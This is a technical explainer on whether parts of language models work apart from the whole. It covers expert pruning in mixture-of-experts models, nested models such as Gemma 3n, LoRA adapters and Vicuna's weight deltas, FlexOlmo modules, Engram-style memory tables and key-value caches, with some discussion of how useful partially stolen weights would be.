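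The model and the scoring rule account for much of the remaining difference. In the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, He and colleagues also removed half the experts. The reduced model averaged 1.4% on six tests of mathematics and science when they chose which experts to keep by how often they were used, and 60.6% when they chose by Fisher score. The full model averaged 51.3%. The reduced model's apparent advantage probably comes from the way the full model was prompted or marked, because the full model scored only 61.9% on GSM8K in their tests, while Lasby and colleagues measured 90.3%. The result is still good evidence that a model can do mathematics with a well-chosen half of its experts.

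A broad selection text can also preserve broad abilities, at least on some tests. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and could remove about half the experts before scores fell below the full model's. General web text worked about as well for selection as mathematics problems did. They compared the texts using MMLU and MathQA, two multiple-choice tests, so the result doesn't contradict the failures in written code that Lasby and colleagues saw with general text.

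### Choosing experts as a group

REAP scores each expert separately, but the experts in a layer work in groups. Two high-scoring experts may do nearly the same job, which makes keeping both wasteful. Tseng and colleagues extended REAP with a score for every pair of experts, which is high if the router often picks the two together and both contribute strongly. Their method, HOPE, then looks for the set of experts whose removal gives the lowest total of individual and pair scores. With half the experts removed, HOPE beat REAP in every comparison on a test of realistic programming work, by up to 6.1 percentage points.

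Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They look for the set of experts that best reproduces the layer's original output:

error = average over sample tokens of ‖output of the full layer − output with only the kept experts‖

There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128 experts, so nobody can try them all. The researchers' method, OptEP, gives each expert a number between 0 and 1 that scales its share of the output. It adjusts all these numbers together to reduce the error, so an expert that duplicates another becomes less useful as the other's number rises. It then keeps the experts with the highest numbers. An optional second step adjusts the weights of the surviving experts to bring the output still closer to the original.

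The method was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. The tests were MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. For each test, experts were selected based on the full model's correct solutions to problems in the same field.

| How they chose the experts | MATH-500, 64 kept | MATH-500, 32 kept | LiveCodeBench, 64 kept | LiveCodeBench, 48 kept |
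|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most used | 66.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| REAP | 94.7% | 76.1% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| OptEP | 95.5% | 83.5% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| OptEP, then adjusted weights | 96.1% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 53.5% |
| Full model | 96.4% | 96.4% | 60.6% | 60.6% |

When half the experts are kept, OptEP's selection is hardly better than those of the best earlier rules. The selection matters more when fewer experts are kept, and larger models seem to tolerate losing more of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 94.7% on MATH-500 with a quarter of its experts and adjusted weights, compared with 97.6% for the full model. With a random quarter of its experts, it scored 0.7%.

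### Three experts out of 6,144

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies three of them, or 0.05%, that the model cannot do without, one in each of three neighbouring layers near the start. The researchers compared disabling these three with disabling three others chosen at random, averaging the random results over five draws.

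| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Perplexity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.70 | 89.6% | 77.8% |
| Without the three super experts | 59.86 | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Without three random experts | 8.71 | 89.8% | 77.8% |

The damage was worse when the model had to reason at length before answering. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and in nearly every answer it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, disabling ten of its more than 15,000 experts reduced the average score on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it was again a poor indicator of the damage.

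Super experts, like the first layer's feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, produce the enormous values at the start of the text that later attention heads rely on. This happens because the router gives them exceptionally high weight when it sends them the first token. Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced later layers' attention to the first token by about 90%. The super weight is a related effect that involves a single parameter.

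Disabling most other experts does little damage if it is done one layer at a time. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) disabled the most heavily weighted of the eight active experts in single layers of OLMoE, a small open model. In the early and middle layers it tested, disabling seven of the eight raised perplexity by less than 9% on average. In the last layer, disabling two raised perplexity by about 17%, and disabling seven raised it by about 54%.

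These results help explain why random halves fail. Keeping a random half of the experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B gives a ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, chance of keeping all three super experts. But missing super experts are only part of the explanation. Mixtral, an older model from the French company Mistral, has one super expert, and disabling it reduced the GSM8K score from 57.3% to 24.3%. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept a random half of Mixtral's experts, the score fell much further, from 47.6% to 3.1%. The rest of the drop probably comes from removing experts from every layer at once, because each layer then passes a slightly wrong vector to the next.

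### Specialization within and across experts

Experts specialize to some extent in different kinds of text, as their name suggests. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* compared the 64 experts per layer that the 35-billion-weight model's router used most for code with the 64 it used most for Wikipedia articles. Only 16% were the same, fewer than the 25% expected by chance.

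In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each neuron in the experts of six models contributed to its layer's output. They used nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. The measure combines the neuron's activity, the router weight of its expert and the size of the weights that carry its result into the residual stream. They then listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each kind of text.

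Two samples from the same field shared 58–74% of their top neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different fields. Samples from the same field also shared important neurons within each expert, so the router picking the same experts doesn't fully explain the overlap. For each field, 66–83% of the neurons that appeared only on that field's list were concentrated in 13–23% of the experts. The router also sent more of the field's text to these experts. But these experts held important neurons for other fields too, and most neurons on a field's list were also on at least one other field's list.

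Although the model routes tokens to whole experts, its knowledge is therefore not divided neatly among them. Each expert contains neurons for several fields, with some fields overrepresented. Deleting an expert weakens several fields but eliminates none, because the rest of each field's neurons are in other experts.

Jha's experiments also suggest that coding ability is not stored in separate coding experts. One experiment kept the half of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B whose importance for coding was highest relative to their importance for general text. The resulting model scored 20.1% on HumanEval+, lower than the model that kept a random half, apparently because the rule discarded experts that matter for every kind of text. Jha also tested whether the version with a quarter of its experts failed particular problems because it lacked the experts for them. The full model did not rely on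 the deleted experts noticeably more for the problems that the smaller version failed than for those it solved.

Some neurons are essential to a model without storing any particular subject. When He and colleagues disabled 12 of the 1.35 million neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, the GSM8K score fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while the average on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. They describe these neurons as critical to mathematics, but they also found that attention to the marker at the start of the text fell by about 70% in the middle layers. The 12 neurons therefore seem to supply the same general signal as super experts, which long written answers need more than multiple-choice questions do.

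If specialization lies in neurons, removing neurons should do less harm than removing whole experts, but the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches by their average score on eleven tests. The full GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 74.7%. It scored 71.9% with three quarters of its neurons, while a published REAP version with three quarters of its experts scored 69.0%. Removing experts did less harm in Qwen3-30B-A3B when half were kept. REAP scored 60.8%, and the better of two neuron methods scored 52.7%.

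Half of a model's neurons may not be enough for every field, even when researchers can choose them individually. Zhou and colleagues first used text from eleven fields to choose which half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B to keep, and the reduced model scored 0.6% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When they used text from only the five fields that involve writing answers, the reduced model scored 63.4%.

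### What half the experts are worth

A well-chosen half of the experts can work as a model on its own when kept with the router, attention blocks, and embedding and output matrices. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, these parts together contain 19 billion of the 36 billion weights. The smaller model can be nearly as good as the original in the field used to select the experts, and considerably worse in others.

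Choosing well which experts to keep requires running the full model on sample text, so an interrupted download is unlikely to produce a good half. A thief who could run the full model would often do better to copy all the weights at lower precision. Jha compared the full Qwen3.6 model, stored at about three bits per weight, with the REAP half at eight bits. The full model took up 17.1 gigabytes and the half 19.75. They did equally well on HumanEval+, but the full model scored 77.5% on MBPP+ and the half 72.8%.

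A model left with a random half of its experts would be close to useless as it stands, though the loss varies by model. On MATH-500, random halves of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0%, while those of GLM-4.5-Air, which also has a shared expert in each layer, averaged 27%. Both full models scored above 96%.

Retraining can recover some of the lost performance. The weight adjustment in OptEP requires the original output of every layer, which someone with only half the experts could not compute. Jha's repair requires only answers from the full model, which someone could collect through a chat service. Jha trained the version with a quarter of its experts on these answers, changing the router, the attention blocks and the shared experts but not the other experts. The training took under three hours on one small machine and raised the HumanEval+ score from 78.7% to 84.1%.

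That version started from a good selection. The closest evidence on bad selections comes from He and colleagues, who fine-tuned poorly chosen halves of Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE on GSM8K practice problems. The halves' scores rose from between 2% and 7% to between 15% and 41%, while the full models reached 51% and 45% after the same fine-tuning. A half that hardly works can therefore still contain much of what a model needs to solve such problems. It is less certain how much training is saved by starting from such a half, because they did not train a model of the same size from scratch for comparison.

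## Parts designed to be detached: Gemma 3n and LoRA adapters

Deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model damages it partly because developers train the experts together and never train the model to run with some removed. Developers can instead train a model so that part of it works without the rest. Google did this with Gemma 3n, a family of open models for phones and laptops, in which a larger model contains a smaller complete one. LoRA adapters are also designed to be separate, but they work only with their base model.

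### A complete model inside a larger one

Gemma 3n uses a design called MatFormer, short for Matryoshka Transformer, after the Russian nesting dolls. *MatFormer* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind and three universities, applies the nesting mainly to the feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block computes a value for each of its neurons and then adds up the neurons' contributions, so it can also run with only the first *m* neurons:

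output(x) = σ(x · W₁[1…m]ᵀ) · W₂[1…m]

Here *x* is the vector that enters the block, W₁[1…m] and W₂[1…m] are the first *m* rows of the block's two matrices, and σ is a fixed function that the block applies to each neuron's value. In an ordinary model the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the first half is no better than any other, but MatFormer's training makes the order matter.

The researchers chose four widths: an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the neurons. At each training step they picked one width at random and ran the model with only that many neurons in every layer. They then computed the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusted the weights they had used. Because they usually picked all four widths equally often, the training reduces the average of four losses:

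average loss = ¼ · (loss at ⅛ width + loss at ¼ width + loss at ½ width + loss at full width)

The first eighth of the neurons is used in every training step, so these neurons have to be useful both with and without the others. The last half is used in only a quarter of the steps and never without the first half, so there is no reason to expect it to work alone. All four sizes use the same attention blocks, embedding matrix and output matrix.

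In a language model with 850 million weights, all the nested models, down to one with 582 million weights, predicted text better than separately trained models of the same size. Training the nested models together took no more computation than training the separate ones. The researchers could also extract models of sizes they had never trained by using different widths in different layers. This worked best when the width grew gradually from the early layers to the later ones.

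An inner model can also replace the full one in a system built around the full one. In image search, for example, the system encodes its stored images once with a large encoder, then encodes each query as it arrives and looks for the closest match. When the researchers encoded the queries with a smaller, separately trained encoder, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the two encoders' vectors were not comparable. With an inner encoder about 40% smaller than the full one, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

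Google's larger Gemma 3n model, E4B, contains the weights of a smaller one, E2B, and a device can run E2B without activating the rest, according to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*. Google trained E2B inside E4B and published both, according to *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025). E2B has about 5 billion weights and E4B about 8 billion. The names refer to the roughly 2 and 4 billion weights that have to be in a device's fast memory. Most of the others are extra embeddings for each layer, which the device can keep in ordinary memory. Developers can also cut models of intermediate size out of E4B by choosing a feed-forward width between 8,192 and 16,384 for each layer and skipping some layers.

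The scores below come from Google's *gemma-3n-E4B-it* model card. The scores for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, are for the versions before instruction training.

| Test | E2B (inner model) | E4B (full model) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| MBPP (code) | 56.6% | 63.6% |
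| HiddenMath (mathematics) | 27.7% | 37.7% |

After correction for guessing, E2B keeps 88% of E4B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It keeps 89% on HumanEval and 87% on TriviaQA, which require written answers, so relative to E4B it writes answers about as well as it chooses them. Most models with layers removed do much worse at writing answers than at choosing them. As in those models, mathematics scores fall further, to 73% of E4B's.

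Ordinary models tolerate losing neurons far less well. When Siam and colleagues removed 35% of the neurons from a 7-billion-weight code model, its HumanEval score roughly halved, even though they had chosen the neurons to minimize the harm. E2B has half as many neurons in each layer as E4B, which is a larger cut, yet the damage is much smaller. The comparison is loose because E2B and E4B also differ in other ways.

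### Nesting in later models

Google seems to have dropped nesting in the next generation. Gemma 4 also comes in sizes called E2B and E4B, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra embeddings for each layer "as in Gemma 3n", but it does not mention MatFormer or an inner model. The Gemma 4 model card lists 35 layers for E2B and 42 for E4B, but this difference alone does not rule out nesting, because an inner model can skip layers.

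Other details suggest that Google trained the two models separately. The technical report lists different training set-ups, with 4,096 chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. Their main embedding matrices have 400 million and 670 million weights for the same vocabulary of 262,000, which implies residual streams about 1,500 and 2,600 numbers wide. In Gemma 3n, by contrast, developers get smaller sizes mainly by narrowing the feed-forward blocks.

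Nvidia has extended the idea to models that have already finished their main training. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-weight model on another 110 billion tokens so that it contained smaller models of 9 and 6 billion weights. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same with Nemotron Nano v3, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. After another 160 billion tokens, it contained models of 23 and 12 billion weights that users can extract without retraining.

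The method first ranks the model's parts by importance, using REAP for the experts, so that each smaller model consists of the highest-ranked parts. It then trains all three sizes to imitate the original model. Because the sizes share weights, training one can make another worse. When the researchers split the training on long texts equally among the sizes, the smaller models improved but the full model got worse, so they used the full model for 50% of this training, the middle one for 30% and the smallest for 20%.

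| Test | 12B inner model | 23B inner model | Full 30B model | Original 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.5% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 55.2% | 67.3% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.4% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Airline customer service | 24.7% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% |

Nesting the inner models barely reduced the full model's performance. The smallest inner model has 40% of the weights and keeps 89% of the original's mathematics score, but only 55% of its score on airline customer service. Nvidia did not train standalone models of the two smaller sizes, so we cannot tell from these scores whether nesting made the inner models worse. The 23B model performed about as well as Alibaba's separately trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, scoring higher on some tests and lower on others.

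Because the smaller models are nested inside the full one, a thief could get a working model from a partial copy. The full model takes up 58.9 gigabytes and the smallest inner model takes up 23.2, about 40% as much. But the inner model's weights are spread across the layers, so the thief would need to know which rows and columns to copy.

### LoRA adapters

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns a correction to some of its matrices:

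W′ = W + BA

W is a matrix of the base model, and W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses in its place. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. At rank 16, the sizes are:

- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- B and A together: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of W

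Multiplying B by A gives a matrix as large as W, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. Such a small correction can be enough to teach a model one person's habits. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to tag films as particular users would. A rank-16 adapter covering every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes, about 1% of the base model's size.

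The product BA is a correction to the output of W, so the adapter works only with the base model. An engineer can keep the two files separate, which lets one base model serve many adapters, or add BA to W once and save the result as an ordinary model.

### Vicuna and its missing base

In March 2023 LMSYS, a team from four American universities, released Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that users had shared online. To comply with LLaMA's licence, they did not publish Vicuna's weights. They subtracted LLaMA's weights from Vicuna's, one by one, and published the differences. Anyone with LLaMA could reverse the subtraction:

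Vicuna = LLaMA + difference

LMSYS warned in the *Vicuna Model Card* that users could not run this "delta model" directly. According to the instructions from FastChat, the team's software project, users had to obtain LLaMA themselves and then run a script that downloaded the differences and added them to LLaMA's weights. For the version with 7 billion weights, the script needed about 30 gigabytes of memory, roughly enough to hold both LLaMA's weights and the differences at two bytes per number.

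The Vicuna file therefore had as many numbers as the complete model, unlike a LoRA adapter. It contained everything Vicuna had learned beyond LLaMA, but it had none of the model's abilities until someone added LLaMA's weights to it.

The arrangement protected Meta's work but not LMSYS's. Anyone who already had LLaMA, with or without permission, could turn the free file into the finished chatbot. For everyone else, the file was a list of small corrections to unknown numbers. LMSYS ended the arrangement in June 2023, when it began publishing complete weights with version 1.3.

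### Moving an adapter to another base model

Someone who has an adapter but not its base model might try it on a similar model. The difficulty is that training fits BA to a particular W and to the vectors that reach that layer. Suppose a developer trains the base model further and W becomes V. The earlier layers have changed as well, so the layer receives a new vector x′ and computes

V·x′ + B·A·x′

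The correction is now added to a different output and calculated from a different input.

Chen and colleagues tested this with an update of Qwen3-4B that kept the architecture and vocabulary but changed the weights. The old adapters loaded without problems, but accuracy at film tagging was 7.2 percentage points lower than with the old base model and fell for 18 of the 19 users. The updated model also got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

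*ReLoRA* (2026) tested adapters made for Llama 3.1 8B on versions of that model trained further on different data. Every updated version did worse with the old adapter than the original had, but how much worse depended on the kind of further training.

An adapter often can't be transferred directly from one generation of a model to the next. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and only six of them have ordinary attention, so some of the adapter's matrices have nothing to attach to. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers and the same stream width as Phi-3.5-mini, but only some of the matrices match in shape. Chen and colleagues tried a published method for converting an adapter between these two models, and it performed poorly.

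They had more success copying the adapter's behaviour. Their system, Heirloom, runs the old base model with its adapter on up to 128 film descriptions and records the probability of each of the 15 possible tags. It then trains a new adapter on the new base model to give the same probabilities. It never uses the tags the user originally chose. Across three changes of model generation, the new adapters were as accurate as the old ones, and at most 1.7 points away from adapters trained again on the user's own tags. On a phone, one transfer took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

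Heirloom works only if the old base model is still available, because the adapter has no behaviour to copy without it. A thief with only the adapter file couldn't use this method. For a phone owner who has both the old and new models, the adapter is worth keeping even though the new model can't load it.

Developers can also train an adapter in a way that makes it easier to move to another model. *GRAFT* (2026) describes one such method, LoRA-X, which restricts the adapter during training to certain directions in the base model's weights and later projects it onto the matching directions of another model. Developers would have to retrain an ordinary adapter under this restriction before LoRA-X could transfer it.

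### FlexOlmo's modules

FlexOlmo combines features of experts and adapters. The Allen Institute for AI and several universities designed it for organizations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then trained seven modules, each on a different collection, such as news, code, mathematics or Reddit posts. The collections stood in for private data.

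To make a module, a data owner copies the public model's feed-forward blocks and adds the copy beside the original, giving each layer two experts. The owner then trains only the copy and a vector that the router uses to select it. Because the public model stays frozen, every owner's module learns to work alongside the same model, even though the owners never exchange data or train together. To join the modules, an engineer puts all their feed-forward blocks into one model and stacks their vectors to form the router. The model with all seven modules has 37 billion weights, about 4.3 billion of them in each module.

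The researchers tested how much this form of training matters in a smaller version with three modules, for mathematics, code and educational text. For comparison, they joined modules whose owners had continued training them on their own data without the frozen public model alongside. They also trained ordinary mixture-of-experts models on all the data at once.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics |
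|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Modules trained without the public model beside them | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| FlexOlmo modules | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| One model trained on all the data, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| One model trained on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

This is the most direct evidence that separability comes from training. The joined models had the same kinds of parts and used the same collections of text, but without the special training, most of the benefit in mathematics disappeared. A separate model trained only on the mathematics collection scored 50.4, so attaching the FlexOlmo module to a shared model did not lower its score. Separability still has a drawback, since the ordinary model that received twice the computation, and so saw all the data, did better on average.

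The full version with seven modules averaged 51.3 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. A short extra round of router training on public text raised its average to 52.4. The best earlier method of combining separately trained models, which averages their predictions, reached 47.6.

An engineer can also remove a module by deleting its feed-forward blocks and its row of the router. Removing the news module lowered scores on writing news articles and hardly changed scores on unrelated tasks. Deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model has a less selective effect.

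Removing the module guarantees that the model no longer contains weights trained on that owner's data, but it does not remove the corresponding skill. A model without the news module can still write news articles, since the public model scored 76.0 for writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo.

Some of the private data used to train a module may also be recoverable from it. The researchers took the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had several models continue each one ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model (which was not trained on the collection), 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module, and 1.6% for the separate mathematics model. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

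Like any set of experts, a stolen FlexOlmo module would not work by itself. But every data owner needs a copy of the public model to train a module, so a thief could easily get one too and combine the two into a working specialist model. The module's 4.3 billion weights would be far less useful if they worked only with a model that its developer kept secret. Likewise, an adapter for a secret model is of little use to anyone outside the company, but if anyone can download the model, a stolen adapter is almost as good as a stolen copy of the finished product.

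## Memory separated from the model that uses it

An adapter or a FlexOlmo module changes how a model processes text, so it needs the right model around it. A stored fact doesn't have to process anything, so memory can be easier to separate, depending on its form. AI developers use the word "memory" for three different things: a table of learned vectors among the model's weights, the intermediate results a model keeps during a conversation, and ordinary text such as notes or user profiles. Almost any model can read the text, but the table and the intermediate results usually need a model trained to read them, or a translator.

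### How Engram looks up a phrase

Most language models keep facts in the same weights that process text. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek moved part of this knowledge into Engram, a table the model consults phrase by phrase. They argue that ordinary models waste their early layers assembling familiar names. They cite an earlier experiment in which the vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the country in layers 1 to 3, the title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6.

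At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. There are too many possible phrases to give each one its own row, so a fixed rule called a hash turns each phrase into a row number. Two phrases can get the same number, so Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables with different rules. It joins all the rows it finds into one vector. One learned matrix turns that vector into *v*, the content to add to the residual stream. Another turns it into *k*, which the model compares with the current stream vector *x* to judge whether the phrase fits the context:

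gate = σ( x · k / √d )

new stream = old stream + gate · v

Here *x* and *k* are first scaled to a standard size, *d* is how many numbers each contains, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the phrase doesn't fit, the gate is close to 0 and the lookup has almost no effect. The original version also mixes in content from a few earlier positions, a step DeepSeek later dropped.

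The table is easy to separate physically. Row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion weights this way, the model ran at most 2.8% slower. But the table does not work alone. Its rows are numbered but not labeled with the phrases they belong to, and turning a row into a word requires the matrices and layers trained with the table.

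### What a model loses without its table

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a model with 26.7 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in Engram. They blocked the table's output and left the rest of the model, called the backbone, unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29–44% of its original scores, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text provided, it kept 81–93%. Most of the reading tests are multiple choice, so correcting for guessing would lower those figures somewhat.

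DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its backbone has 552 billion weights and Engram has 196 billion, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The table is split evenly between two layers and also covers phrases of four tokens, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the table to zero in this model and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with a similar table. PopQA asks about little-known people and works, NQ-open uses questions people typed into a search engine, and CMMLU is a multiple-choice test in Chinese.

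| Test | DeepSeek, full | DeepSeek, table zeroed | Qwen, full | Qwen, table zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| NQ-open | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The models still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. The DeepSeek model lost 70% of its PopQA score but only 17% of its TriviaQA score, while the smaller model of Cheng and colleagues lost 71% on TriviaQA. A larger backbone probably learns many common facts itself, so that the table holds mainly rare ones. How much knowledge a copied table contains therefore depends on the model it came from.

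The gate's value is also higher for rare facts. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of the gates in the DeepSeek model was 0.035 for the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 for the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues stored the table at about one bit per number rather than eight, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Across PopQA, this rougher table lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. The average loss was 3.9 points, so someone copying the table could shrink it from 203 gigabytes to about 26 and keep most of its facts.

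Nobody has measured the effect on reasoning as cleanly. Cheng and colleagues left reasoning out of their test because the backbone had always had the table during training, and they expected removing it to make results on mixed tasks too noisy. Their other results suggest that reasoning would suffer somewhat. They also trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, with more experts instead of a table. The Engram model beat it by 3 points on MMLU and 5 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The vectors in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model, so the table seems to save the backbone several layers of work. If so, removing the table leaves fewer layers for reasoning, as well as taking away facts.

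A table can be useless even inside its own model. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a model trained with about 10 billion weights and a phrase table of another 1.8 billion. The gates closed during training, and deleting the table changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%. Vollmer released the model without it. A large file labelled as a model's memory may contain little that the model uses.

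### Changing the facts in a table

If the table holds facts and the backbone does the processing, replacing rows should change the model's answers without retraining the rest. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a phrase table. For each new fact, the method first calculates the change to the looked-up vector that would make the model give the new answer. It then divides that change among the rows that the question's wording triggers, changing rows for short or common phrases least because many unrelated sentences use them.

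After the researchers wrote 2,000 invented facts into the memory, the edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of rewordings the researchers had held back. The score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Lookup still depends on wording rather than meaning, so about 2% of the rewordings triggered none of the changed rows. These accounted for half of the failures on reworded questions.

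A table can supply facts for reasoning but doesn't combine them. *User as Engram* (2026) describes writing facts about individual users into a small model's table. An edit had no effect at positions where its phrase did not occur, but the table could not join two facts. Cai and colleagues had more success with questions that require several changed facts in a row. Their method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly, and was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its steps. Each written step can contain the phrase that triggers the next fact, so the table supplies the facts one at a time and the backbone connects them.

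Moving a table to another model is harder than changing its rows, because the new model has no matrices that fit it. *Memory Grafting* (2026) solves this by training the new model with the table in place. The researchers ran a finished model over common phrases, saved its vector at the end of each phrase, and gave the frozen vectors to a new model during its main training. New models with about 0.9 billion weights did better than similar models with an ordinary Engram table or no table. Vectors from one model can therefore serve as memory in another, but the second model has to be trained to use them.

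### Apple's memory banks

Apple's design looks up memory by topic instead of by phrase. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each group at the levels in use has its own block of weights. For a new question, a small separate model finds the closest group at each level, and the software adds the matching blocks to the language model's feed-forward layers as extra neurons. For example, a model with 160 million weights receives 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

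To measure what the lookup contributes, the researchers also trained one general-purpose block of the same size and used it for every question. The table compares the two setups on tests that need specific facts and on tests of reading and common knowledge.

| Model | Specific facts, matching blocks | Specific facts, general block | Reading and common knowledge, matching blocks | Reading and common knowledge, general block |
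|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 40.3% | 35.7% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| 410 million weights | 45.9% | 41.8% | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| 1.4 billion weights | 54.9% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 64.4% |

As with Engram, losing the right memory harms factual recall and hardly affects reading. The difference in recall looks small because it is averaged over many subjects. On the atomic numbers of chemical elements, a narrow subject, the 410-million-weight model scored 70% with its full bank and 20% when the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth. The remaining 94% of a memory bank can therefore be nearly useless for a particular subject, while the model still works normally on most others.

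Pouransari and colleagues also added memory banks to three already trained models without changing their weights. Accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2% for Google's Gemma 3 270M and from 53.4% to 90.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B stayed at 96.6%, but its average score on specific facts rose from 46.6% to 50.5%. The design therefore works with different models, but the researchers trained a new bank for each one on 1.1 trillion tokens and did not try moving a bank between models.

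### The key-value cache

During a conversation, a model builds up a second kind of memory outside its weights. In each layer, the attention block computes two vectors for every token: a *key*, which helps determine the token's relevance to later ones, and a *value*, which is what they take in:

key = K · x

value = V · x

relevance = query · key / √d

*K* and *V* are matrices of the model, *x* is the vector at the earlier token, *d* is the length of the key, and the query is a vector the model computes at the current token with a third matrix. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the code that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

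The cache is large. For each token, Qwen3-8B stores eight keys and eight values in each of its 36 layers, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens at two bytes per number. The text of the same conversation would take up some tens of kilobytes. The original model can recompute the cache from the text, so the cache adds no information and saves only the time and computation needed to reread the text.

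A model with different weights normally can't use the cache. It computes its queries with a different matrix, so they don't match the stored keys, and its later layers need different values. The two models often also differ in their number of layers or the length of their keys, in which case the cache doesn't fit. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the problem as translation from one model's cache into another's.

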